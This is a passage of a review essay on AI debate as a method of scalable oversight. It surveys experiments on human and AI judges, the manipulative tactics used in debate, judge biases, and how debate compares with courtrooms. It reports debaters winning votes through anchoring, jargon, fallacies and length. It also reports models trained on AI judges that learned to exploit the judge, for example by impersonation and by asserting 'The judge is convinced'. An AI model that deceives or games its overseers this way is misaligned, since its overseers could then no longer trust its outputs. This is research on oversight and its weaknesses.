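*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already had views about the topic, COVID-19, whereas few people have strong feelings about the plot of an obscure story. The study recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, and asked them whether claims about COVID-19 were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks, which someone who believes in masks could easily get wrong.

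Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, citing sources. They had three rounds with fixed turns and no interruptions, and the judge could question them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but barely changed with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views finished at 71.1% after debate and about 56% after consultancy. Sceptical judges finished at 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

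In the consultancies, a single AI often talked judges out of a correct belief. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. Among judges with mainstream views, the figure was 39.5%. In debates, where one AI argued against the judge's answer and another defended it, about 87% of the mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it.

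All these results with human judges concern COVID-19, and Rahman and colleagues describe testing climate claims with AI judges. However, they report an advantage for debate of 4% to 10% with human judges across both subjects in their abstract for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

Rahman and colleagues also used two language models to identify persuasion strategies in the arguments. Both models found that debaters presented conflicting evidence for 67% of the claims, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. Appeals to critical thinking and alternative explanations each appeared for roughly a quarter of the claims in debate. The models rarely found stories, attempts to build rapport or appeals to empathy. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the debaters relied more on direct, logical persuasion than on emotional persuasion.

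This is reassuring about emotional appeals, but it doesn't tell us which strategies changed anyone's mind. A debater can also present conflicting evidence with much more confidence than it warrants, and the strategies Rahman and colleagues report don't include sounding certain, repeating a point or writing at length. They also hadn't trained GPT-4o to win these debates. A model trained against human judges might have learned different, more effective strategies.

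### Better evidence and better delivery

Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. counted a debater as more persuasive if judges chose its answer more often. A debater can achieve this by finding a better quotation, explaining it more clearly or sounding more certain. Best-of-N sampling doesn't separate these, because it selects among whole arguments that may differ in all three. The debaters' greater use of quotations suggests that better evidence accounts for much of the improvement in accuracy, but their delivery may also have improved.

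Matching a debater with a copy of itself would also hide an effect of delivery. Suppose a debater's rating is 100 points higher when it argues for correct answers than for incorrect ones, which gives the judge an accuracy of 64%. Suppose also that confident phrasing adds 200 points on either side. If both copies use it, the gap stays at 100 points and accuracy at 64%. If only the dishonest copy uses it, that copy leads by 100 points and accuracy falls to 36%. An experimenter who tested only matched copies would conclude that confident phrasing was harmless.

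Khan and colleagues' tournament included unequal opponents, but they differed in both how well they found evidence and how they wrote. To separate the two, researchers in 2026 kept the case the same and changed only its presentation.

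## The 2026 Brown experiment: changing the presentation and keeping the case

Liu and colleagues at Brown University had language models write debates about detective stories, then rewrote only one side's speeches in a more manipulative style. They asked 369 people to read one debate each and pick the side accusing the real culprit. About half the rewritten speeches defended the right answer, and the rest defended a wrong one.

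### Seventeen versions of each mystery

The team took four stories from a puzzle website whose readers vote on who committed the crime. In each debate, the honest debater accuses the culprit, and the dishonest debater accuses the innocent suspect who looked guiltiest to the website's readers. In "The Diamond Necklace", a wealthy hostess leaves a necklace on her bed during a party. The culprit is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the thick carpet. The innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, who visited a restroom with a view of the necklace and wears a baggy suit with large pockets.

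Each debate has six turns. The debaters first describe the case without accusing anyone, then each argues for its accusation, and finally each answers the other's. They can interpret the story's facts differently but can't invent new ones. The judges never see the story and can't ask questions. Each debate is roughly 600 to 800 words long.

The team tested four tactics. *Anchoring* usually means giving too much weight to the first thing one hears. In the anchoring condition, the debater picks one reason from its opening and keeps returning to it, asking whether the other side's points outweigh it. In the *jargon* condition, it describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language. In the team's example, a witness who is wrong about one detail shows "a localized temporal inconsistency rather than a system-wide credibility failure". In the *fallacy* condition, the debater uses one of seven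 forms of bad reasoning, such as treating a single outburst as proof of a defendant's character. In the *length* condition, it makes a longer case than it needs to. The team left out confirmation bias, the subject of Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias*, because it is hard to induce through wording alone.

The team made 17 debates for each of four stories, 68 in all. One was plain, and the other sixteen covered four tactics, each used by either side in two versions. Only the altered side's argument and rebuttal changed. Both sides also had to score at least 27 out of 30 for debating quality from an AI rater, even when one of them was committing fallacies on purpose.

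The judges earned $4.50, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. Of the 400 people who finished, the team excluded two who couldn't say what the story was about and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute. The reading-speed limit was not in the team's preregistered plan.

### Separating influence from correctness

Call the side that speaks first A and the other side B. For each judge, let Y be 1 if the judge picks A and 0 if the judge picks B. Let X be +1 if A uses a tactic, −1 if B uses one, and 0 if neither does. The team then fitted this model:

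logit P(Y = 1) = α + βX

The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). α describes how strongly judges lean towards A when neither side uses a tactic, and β is how far a tactic moves the log-odds towards the side that uses it. The equation doesn't depend on who is guilty, so if tactics win votes for true and false accusations alike, β is positive even when accuracy doesn't change.

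Log-odds are hard to interpret, so the team converted β into a shift in probability:

Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The fitted values, α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, imply that judges pick A 69.3% of the time when A uses a tactic and 52.0% of the time when B does. Half the difference is 8.6 percentage points. The formula halves the difference because moving the tactic from B to A both takes it away from B and gives it to A.

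The 95% interval for this shift runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points (p = 0.002), so the tactics as a group probably won votes, though the effect could be small. The interval accounts for the sampling of judges but not for the choice of stories, and the experiment used only four stories.

The separate estimates are much less certain:

| Tactic | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
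| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |

None of the four estimates is statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. Only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each tactic. The estimates also don't differ significantly from one another, so we can't conclude that length works better than jargon.

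Overall accuracy does not show the tactics' effect. Judges were right in 51.4% of the plain debates and 51.5% of the altered ones, but they sided with the altered speeches in 174 of 297 debates. If the honest and dishonest sides used the tactics about equally often, these figures imply accuracy of about 60% when the honest side used a tactic and 43% when the dishonest side did.

The model fits the plain debates less well. Judges picked A in 70.8% of them, in 66.9% of the debates where A used a tactic, and in 49.7% of those where B did. Compared with the plain debates, then, tactics helped B but not A. The model assumes that tactics help both sides equally, and it predicts that A wins 61.0% of the plain debates, almost ten points too low. This may be chance, because only 72 people judged a plain debate. It may also mean that tactics mainly help whoever speaks second.

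### What training would reward

Training can reward a tactic that does not change average accuracy, and the team's model helps show how strong the incentive might be. As an illustration, suppose judges pick the honest side 60% of the time when both debaters argue plainly (log-odds of 0.405). Suppose also that a tactic moves the log-odds by 0.35 towards whoever uses it, which is close to the team's estimate of β. Accuracy then falls to 51% (log-odds of 0.055) if only the dishonest side uses the tactic, and rises to 68% (log-odds of 0.755) if only the honest side does.

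| Judge accuracy | Honest side argues plainly | Honest side uses the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest side argues plainly | 60% | 68% |
| Dishonest side uses the tactic | 51% | 60% |

The average of 51% and 68% is almost exactly 60%, so average accuracy would hide the effect.

Each debater still has an incentive to use the tactic, whatever the other does. Using it raises the dishonest debater's win rate from 40% to 49% against an opponent that doesn't use it, and from 32% to 40% against one that does. The honest debater gains just as much. If both use the tactic and the two effects cancel, accuracy returns to 60%.

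They might not cancel, because some tactics suit a liar better. In a straw man, for example, which is one of the seven fallacies, a debater misstates the opponent's claim and then refutes the misstatement. A debater that has learned never to mislead can't do this. If only dishonest debaters use such a tactic, accuracy stays at 51%, and a debater wins hardly more often by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a lie.

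The damage also depends on how good the judges already are. The same 0.35 shift in log-odds would take judges who are right 90% of the time to 86%, and those who are right 80% of the time to 74%. But a debater could combine tactics. If two tactics each shifted the log-odds by 0.35 and their effects added up, judges who started at 60% would fall to 43%, and dishonest debaters would win most of the time. Liu and colleagues tested one tactic at a time, so we don't know whether the effects add up.

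They also told their debaters which tactic to use, so the experiment can't show that training would produce these tactics. There is some evidence that models trained on an AI judge's verdicts find tactics of their own. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that argued without an opponent before a weakened judge learned on its own to use impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". These tactics are cruder than jargon or anchoring, and a human judge might not fall for them. With an opponent, an additional rebuttal turn partly made up for the judge's weakness.

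### Does it help to speak first?

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the tactics. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Judges sided with the debater using a tactic 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

The honest debater spoke first in "The Diamond Necklace" and a story about a missing quarterback, and second in stories about a briefcase and a trophy. The team describes this design as balanced, but the order never changed within a story, so we can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% for the quarterback story to 29% for the briefcase story. The briefcase and trophy debates may simply have been harder.

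The original puzzles don't seem to have been harder, though. Of the website readers' guilty votes for the two suspects in each debate, 68% went to the culprit in the first pair of stories and 72% in the second. But those readers had the whole story, whereas the judges had only the reasons the debaters presented, so a puzzle that is easy for readers can still be hard for judges.

The obvious remedy is to run each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). Their debaters also wrote each round simultaneously, because sequential turns had favoured the second debater, which is the opposite of the Brown result.

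Even if the order effect is real, it is easier to deal with than a persuasive style, because developers control who speaks first but not the style a debater chooses. If they choose the order at random, any advantage becomes the kind of random error that Buhl and colleagues' safety case can tolerate.

### Judges who noticed the tactic

After the verdict, the team asked judges whether they had noticed any biased arguing. Of those who had read an altered debate, 55% said they had, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 88 of the 297 judges of altered debates could say which side was using a tactic, and only 33 could say which tactic it was. Length was the easiest to recognise, but even for length only about one judge in five named both the right side and the right tactic.

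The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulative side had voted for it 48% of the time, against 63% for the other judges (p = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that people who recognise a manipulative argument may discount it. However, judges answered this question after voting, and someone who has just rejected a debater's case may be more likely to call that debater biased. That would produce the same pattern even if no judge had noticed the manipulation while reading.

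The 88 judges were also no more accurate than the rest (52% against 51%). Discounting the side that uses a tactic improves a verdict only when that side is wrong, and a judge who punishes jargon wherever it appears will also punish some honest debaters.

Knowing about the tactics in advance didn't help either. Judges who said they were familiar with the tactic in their debate sided with the debater using it as often as other judges did. This is consistent with the Duke team's finding that warning jurors didn't work.

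Judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their verdicts were right. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to have sided with the debater using the tactic. Carro and colleagues found the reverse in debates without planted tactics, where accuracy rose from 61% to 74% when they kept only verdicts with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this contrast to the tactics, but a developer who planned to discard unsure verdicts would need to check that confidence predicts accuracy in their own debates.

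The judges' written explanations also hint that relying on physical evidence might help. Judges who did so were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on anything else. Most of this difference comes from "The Diamond Necklace", where the decisive clue was the marks in the carpet. There, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

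Paying attention to physical evidence also didn't protect judges from the tactics. In the altered debates, 31 of the 45 judges who did so still voted for the side using a tactic. Judges who looked for contradictions seemed more resistant, with only two of eight voting for that side, but eight people are too few to support a conclusion. The team suggests, but hasn't tested, asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before they vote. Legal scholars have proposed similar checklists for court judges.

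### How far the design supports the title

The pooled result shows that judges' votes depended on something other than which side was right, and a training process would reward that. But several features of the design make the paper's title, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, stronger than the evidence.

The judges were right 51% of the time in plain debates, about as often as a coin toss, so they had little accuracy for the tactics to undermine. In Khan and colleagues' trial with verified quotations, human judges were right 88% of the time. We can't tell from the Brown experiment whether jargon would change many votes in debates like those, where the honest side can often produce a decisive passage.

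"Cognitive biases" is also a doubtful description of what persuaded the judges. In the length condition, the debater added a second reason to its argument and another to its rebuttal, each with its own supporting facts. A judge who finds two reasons more convincing than one isn't necessarily making a mistake. One judge preferred the case against Colonel Barrow "because it highlights the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets". The debater accusing him was using the length tactic, and the pockets are the additional reason in the team's published sample list of arguments for this story. The judge may well have responded to the added evidence rather than the length.

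The fallacies changed the reasoning, so they aren't purely a matter of presentation either. Anchoring and jargon are therefore the closest tests of presentational dominance. Their estimated effects, 9.2 and 7.2 points, are about as large as the pooled estimate, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own.

The team also selected altered debates by their effect on AI judges. Six AI models judged each altered debate before any person saw it. The team kept the debate only if at least one model switched to the side using the tactic and none switched away, and otherwise had it rewritten. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates in which the tactic had already swayed at least one AI judge. Each rewrite also gave the altered side another chance to produce a persuasive speech, while the plain debates were never rewritten. Plain speeches rewritten until they swayed an AI judge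 might also have won more votes from people.

One argument for this selection is that training also keeps what works, so a tactic that has survived a filter may be a better guide to how a trained debater would behave than an average attempt would be. But a fair test would have put the plain speeches through the same filter.

The experiment left out several kinds of dominance. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had proposed recording interruptions, because they can affect how confident and persuasive a speaker seems, but the experiment's debaters wrote in fixed turns and couldn't interrupt. The paper also listed verbosity and confidence among the features that might sway a judge. The experiment tested length, but it told debaters to keep the certainty of their claims the same when they changed style, which rules out the kind of confident delivery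 that the Duke team studied. Even the anchoring debaters had to keep answering their opponents, so the experiment didn't test the stubborn repetition that OpenAI's judges had struggled with.

The most serious problem is that the opponent could not answer the tactic. To keep the two versions of a debate comparable, the team left the opponent's speeches unchanged. It also had each debater respond to a fixed summary of the other side's claim instead of what the other side actually said. A debater could therefore commit a fallacy without the opponent pointing it out, or use a technical term without the opponent explaining that it added nothing. Liu and colleagues write that presentation can sway judges "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond", but in these debates the opponent could respond only to the accusation.

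Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on the opponent exposing such tricks. The Brown experiment measured how judges react when the opponent doesn't. A follow-up could show the opponent the altered speech, let it write a new rebuttal, and measure how many of the 8.6 points remain. The result would support debate if most of them disappeared, but would make the title much easier to defend if most remained.

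## When the weak judge is itself an AI

Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge 68 debates. Training a model by debate would take far more verdicts, so developers would probably leave most of them to AI judges. Researchers also use weak AI judges as cheap substitutes for people supervising a stronger system.

### Nine tasks and four judges

By 2024, most tests of debate had let the debaters read a story that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether debate also helps a judge who can see everything but reasons less well than the debaters. They took 128 two-answer questions from each of nine existing sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted. In the other six, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Five of these covered subjects including mathematics, logic and general knowledge,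 and the sixth had questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. The judges were Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all the tasks, but it compared less favorably with having the judge answer the question alone. On the article tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, but all four did best when they read the article themselves. On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate (p = 0.037). Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did better alone, and so did Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

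Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters and didn't need one. The two judges in between were the best test of overseeing a stronger system, and debate helped them little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues suspected that developers had mostly trained these models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate was unfamiliar to them.

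They also tested letting the AI choose which answer to defend. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for its own answer, and judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In *open debate*, an opponent argues for the other answer, and judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. Judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy on the article tasks, and the two formats were roughly equal on the others. So part of debate's lead in the main experiment came from the rule that made consultants defend a wrong answer half the time. But rewarding an AI for wrong answers in training will produce more of them, so catching those may matter more than overall accuracy.

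### A critic that the judge has to check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal did not assign sides to the debaters. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, and judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program can check.

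If most solutions are right, a judge can be accurate by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored how well each judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified wrong ones, and averaged the two scores. They also reviewed samples of the verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution for itself. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which it had:

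| Debater and judge | Problems | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

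The first three gains are statistically significant, though the larger Qwen pair's gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had nothing to learn from it.

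Those two judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its disagreement as testimony. A judge that summarises the speeches may depend on how convincing they sound, while style probably has little effect on one that works through the problem. Elasky and colleagues didn't vary the debaters' style, so this is an inference from how the judges behaved. Five pairs are also too few to separate the effect of a better critic from that of a judge that checks, because the same two pairs lacked both.

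### When the debaters may change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, from July 2026, compares debate with a cooperative format. Jiang, Chen and colleagues gave two strong models difficult multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 on which the models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative format, the models looked for the claim their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer.

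The weak judges' accuracy averaged 62.1% with cooperation and 49.2% with debate, across two pairs of models, three sets of questions and two judges. Because one of the two answers was always right, random guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 57.0% when judges read the two models' arguments without any exchange between the models, so the back-and-forth of debate seems to have lowered accuracy in this experiment.

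Whether cooperation or debate worked better depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge, but debate beat cooperation by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues left the other pair of experts out of this comparison because the judges for that pair differed too little in ability.

Cooperation may have worked well for weak judges mainly because it left them little to decide. The two experts ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. It would have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and always siding with the stronger model in each pair, which was right 64.6% of the time on average.

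If the judge accepts whatever the experts agree on, the outcome depends on which expert changes its answer. GPT-4o changed its answer at 86% of its decisions and Claude Sonnet 4 at 46%, so Claude largely determined the result. On the hardest questions, where Claude's confidence poorly predicted whether it was right, accuracy was about 38% when this pair cooperated and about 57% when the judge read separate arguments. A persistent expert can therefore win by getting the other expert to change its answer, without impressing the judge. Jiang and colleagues assumed that both models were trying to find the truth, and accept that a dishonest one would be a problem for either format.

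### Judges who probably knew the answer

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges debates on the same scientific and technical topics that they had used with people. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
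| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. Human judges gained far more but finished at 57.6%, well below every AI judge here except Gemma. The AI judges' training data probably included these facts already, so debate had little to add.

Gemma's result is the most worrying. It picked the right statement almost three-quarters of the time without a debate, but about half the time after reading both sides. The debaters had equal turns of at most 100 words, so neither could have won by writing more. Carro and colleagues don't say which arguments changed Gemma's answers, and a debate might make a weak model less accurate for reasons unrelated to style.

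To imitate judges with firm opinions, the team also instructed some models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more likely to answer in line with whichever belief it had been given. When assigned false beliefs, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may partly measure instruction-following. Each judge was told to answer from its assigned point of view but also to abandon that view if the arguments were strong enough, and a model could reasonably prioritize either instruction.

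### Why the results conflict

Debate can help a judge by supplying facts or by exposing bad reasoning. A judge that hasn't seen an article needs the facts, and even a poor reasoner can use a decisive quotation. This is probably why debate looked best in Khan and colleagues' trials and on Kenton and colleagues' article tasks. When the judge can see everything, it has to evaluate arguments it might not have been able to produce, and the results are mixed.

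The judge's initial accuracy limits how much benefit an experiment can find. A judge who is already right 92% of the time can gain at most eight percentage points from debate but can lose many more. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it fills a gap in the judge's knowledge, and less when it has to overturn a belief. Their own results complicate this account, because debate helped their human judges even though about half of them held false beliefs about the topic.

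The same performance can also look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, judges who answered alone chose from all the options and were right 19.6% of the time. Debate narrowed the options to two, and accuracy was almost 30 percentage points higher. That improvement comes from the shortlist, and a judge could have had it without reading the arguments. Accuracy was almost eight points lower with debate than with two separate arguments, which provide the same shortlist.

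These findings only partly fit the threshold conjecture. Gemma 7B in 2024 and Gemma-3-4B in 2026 both did worse with debate on questions where they could see everything, as one would expect of judges below a threshold. But Pro 1.5, the strongest judge in its experiment, also did worse with debate. Debate might therefore work best for judges that are somewhat weaker than the debaters. Carro and colleagues interpret their results this way, but only tentatively, because they didn't directly vary the difference in ability.

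A judge's skill at the task isn't enough to locate the threshold either. Gemini 3 Flash benefited from a critic even though it could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit from one. The tasks differ, so these percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer would learn more by measuring whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic tells it.

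These experiments also don't test the part of the conjecture about training. Irving and Askell expected debaters trained with a judge that has a weakness to learn to exploit it. In all four experiments, the researchers prompted existing models to argue, and none of the debaters learned from the judge's verdicts. A judge that copes with these debaters could fall below the threshold once the debaters have been trained. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

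### The order of the speeches

The simplest way to test whether an AI judge responds to presentation is to show it the same two texts in both orders. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,120 pairs of answers to ordinary questions in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not choose the same answer both times for 25.3% of the pairs, a small Qwen model for 44.4% and Llama 3 8B for 76.2%. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where all the answers came from one model and were similar in quality. Two copies of one debater may present a judge with similarly close choices. Human evaluators in the study also contradicted themselves on about a third of the pairs for complex questions.

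AI judges show the same weakness in debates. Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often favoured one position, and did so more in debate than when answering alone. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts on debates about COVID-19 and climate were sensitive to speaking order.

It is less certain whether speaking second helps a debater. Kenton and colleagues compared debates in which both sides wrote at once with debates in which the second debater could read the first one's latest speech, and judge accuracy didn't differ significantly. They concluded that the second speaker's advantage was unimportant. But average accuracy is a poor test, because such an advantage would barely change it if the honest debater spoke second in half the debates.

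*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an earlier experiment from Carro's group, counts wins by speaking order. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each of the six pairs held 290 debates in which they took turns speaking. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates. The second speaker had one more chance to attack its opponent's case, and its opponent couldn't answer its last speech. These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether speaking second led the judge into error.

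The second speaker's advantage could instead have come from the side it was given. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a fictitious judge who disagreed with its usual opinion, and it often switched sides to please that judge. Haiku, the actual judge, had instructions to be objective. The second speaker received the remaining side, which was often the one that the first speaker had originally believed. If Haiku shared many of these opinions, that side would have been easier to defend. This is plausible because debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed, and Haiku chose the same side of a question in about 86% of the debates on it, whoever was arguing.

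Human judges in the Brown experiment seemed to favour the first speaker instead, so the direction of the effect may depend on the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that randomising the order was enough, and that running every debate in both orders doubled the number of runs without making the verdicts more accurate.

### Length and tone

In a 2023 paper cited by Elasky and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but were biased towards verbose answers. Khan and colleagues saw the same bias in their AI judges. Most debate experiments now give both sides the same word limit, so they can't measure how large the bias is.

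Tone is harder to separate from content. Feng and colleagues suggest that a dominant tone, or a phrase that an answer keeps repeating, may explain some of the inconsistent verdicts they saw. They illustrate this with individual cases, but they didn't rewrite an answer in a more dominant tone and count how many verdicts changed. Their explanation is therefore a hypothesis, and we can't tell from the cases how often it is true.

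Their other results make it worth testing. Across 13 models, the judges that contradicted themselves most often also tended to do badly on a benchmark that pairs a correct response with a wrong one written to be superficially appealing (a correlation of about 0.8). More capable models may simply do better on both measures. Feng and colleagues attribute the contradictions to judges applying different criteria to different pairs of answers. Asking a judge to write its own criteria first reduced its contradictions by 16.1%.

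*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) tries to measure how much AI judges respond to legal content and how much to rhetoric. AI advocates received either the facts of a case alone or the facts and a summary of the arguments made in the real case. If advocates had been winning by fluent writing alone, the summary should have made no difference. In 14 of 20 combinations of models, judges were harder to persuade when the advocates had the summary. This suggests that content mattered somewhat, but the differences were generally small and none was statistically significant. In a second test of the same question, only one pairing of advocate and judge showed a significant effect. The evidence is too weak to show that AI judges ignore rhetoric or that they depend on it.

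*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) examines emotional tone. AI jurors with different backgrounds and politics read emotional statements by defendants in controversial criminal cases. A statement could help or harm the defendant, and the jurors' early impressions tended to persist. No opposing speaker answered the defendant, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate.

The experiment on moral dilemmas hints that aggressive argument isn't reliably persuasive. GPT-5 compared arguments that a model had written for and against its own beliefs, and rated those against its beliefs as clearer, more relevant and more likely to attack the opponent. Yet debaters lost more often when they argued against their beliefs. They may have lost because they had the less popular side, but if so, their clarity and aggression didn't make up for it.

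### Repeated rebuttal

An AI judge might also give in to a debater who keeps disputing the same point. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), by Kim and Khashabi, studies sycophancy under rebuttal, a model's tendency to agree with a user who disputes its answer. It cites an earlier experiment, FlipFlop, in which challenging models' answers lowered their performance. In both, the model has already given an answer and the user is speaking to it directly. A debate judge normally gives one verdict at the end and hears two speakers arguing opposite sides, so it has less reason to please either.

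In debates, extra rounds have made little difference. Kenton and colleagues cut the number of turns from three to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. Elasky and colleagues also compared individual verdicts, which can reveal changes that cancel out in an average. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who read the rebuttals agreed with judges who read only the opening speeches on 94% to 99% of verdicts. The rebuttals, including any persistence in them, could therefore have changed at most 6% of verdicts. Both sides had the same number of speeches, though, so this doesn't show what would happen if one side kept repeating an objection that the other had already answered.

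Persistence may have more effect on a panel of AI judges that discuss their verdict. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate, vote, and then deliberate. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% before deliberation to 44.0% afterward. Minority judges with the right answer gave it up somewhat more often than those with a wrong answer corrected it, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

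## How AI debate differs from a courtroom

The Duke listeners stood in for jurors, so it matters how closely a debate judge's position resembles a juror's. In an American trial, witnesses supply the facts and lawyers argue about them. An AI debater does both, and usually no third party decides what the judge may hear.

| | US criminal jury trial | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the floor | A trial judge, who doesn't decide the facts | The format, usually fixed turns |
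| Form | Spoken, with the speakers in view | Usually written |
| Evidence | The trial judge can exclude it | Usually anything that fits the length limit, though some formats verify quotations |
| Burden of proof | On the prosecution | Usually equal |
| Penalty for lying | Possible prosecution for perjury (witnesses) | A lost debate, if the judge notices |
| Who answers questions | Witnesses | Debaters, or earlier copies of them |
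| Use of the verdict | Decides one case | Can also train the debaters |

### Who may speak, and when

The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) sets out the rules for federal trials. These rules show how American law handles the same problems, though they didn't govern the trials the Duke team recorded, which took place in a state court a year before the rules came into force. Under Rule 611, the court should exercise "reasonable control" over how lawyers question witnesses and present evidence, so that the procedure is effective for finding the truth, avoids wasting time, and protects witnesses from harassment.

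A trial judge can stop a lawyer who keeps talking over a witness. Conley and colleagues suggested that judges step in as soon as the two speak at once, because interruptions may affect how jurors see the facts. They also note that a lawyer can object to repetitive or harassing questions from the other side, but that judges have wide discretion over such objections.

A lawyer can also control a witness without interrupting. Rule 611 ordinarily allows leading questions, which suggest their own answers, in cross-examination. Levit describes research on yes-or-no questions that contain an assumption. A witness who answers yes or no to "Did you lock the door after you hit him?" seems to admit hitting him. Witnesses can resist by correcting the question, adding information nobody asked for, or replying without confirming the assumption. If a witness avoids the question or refuses to answer, the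 court can compel an answer. Nobody could compel an answer in OpenAI's free-text debates, and the team later wrote rules that forced debaters to concede or contest each objection.

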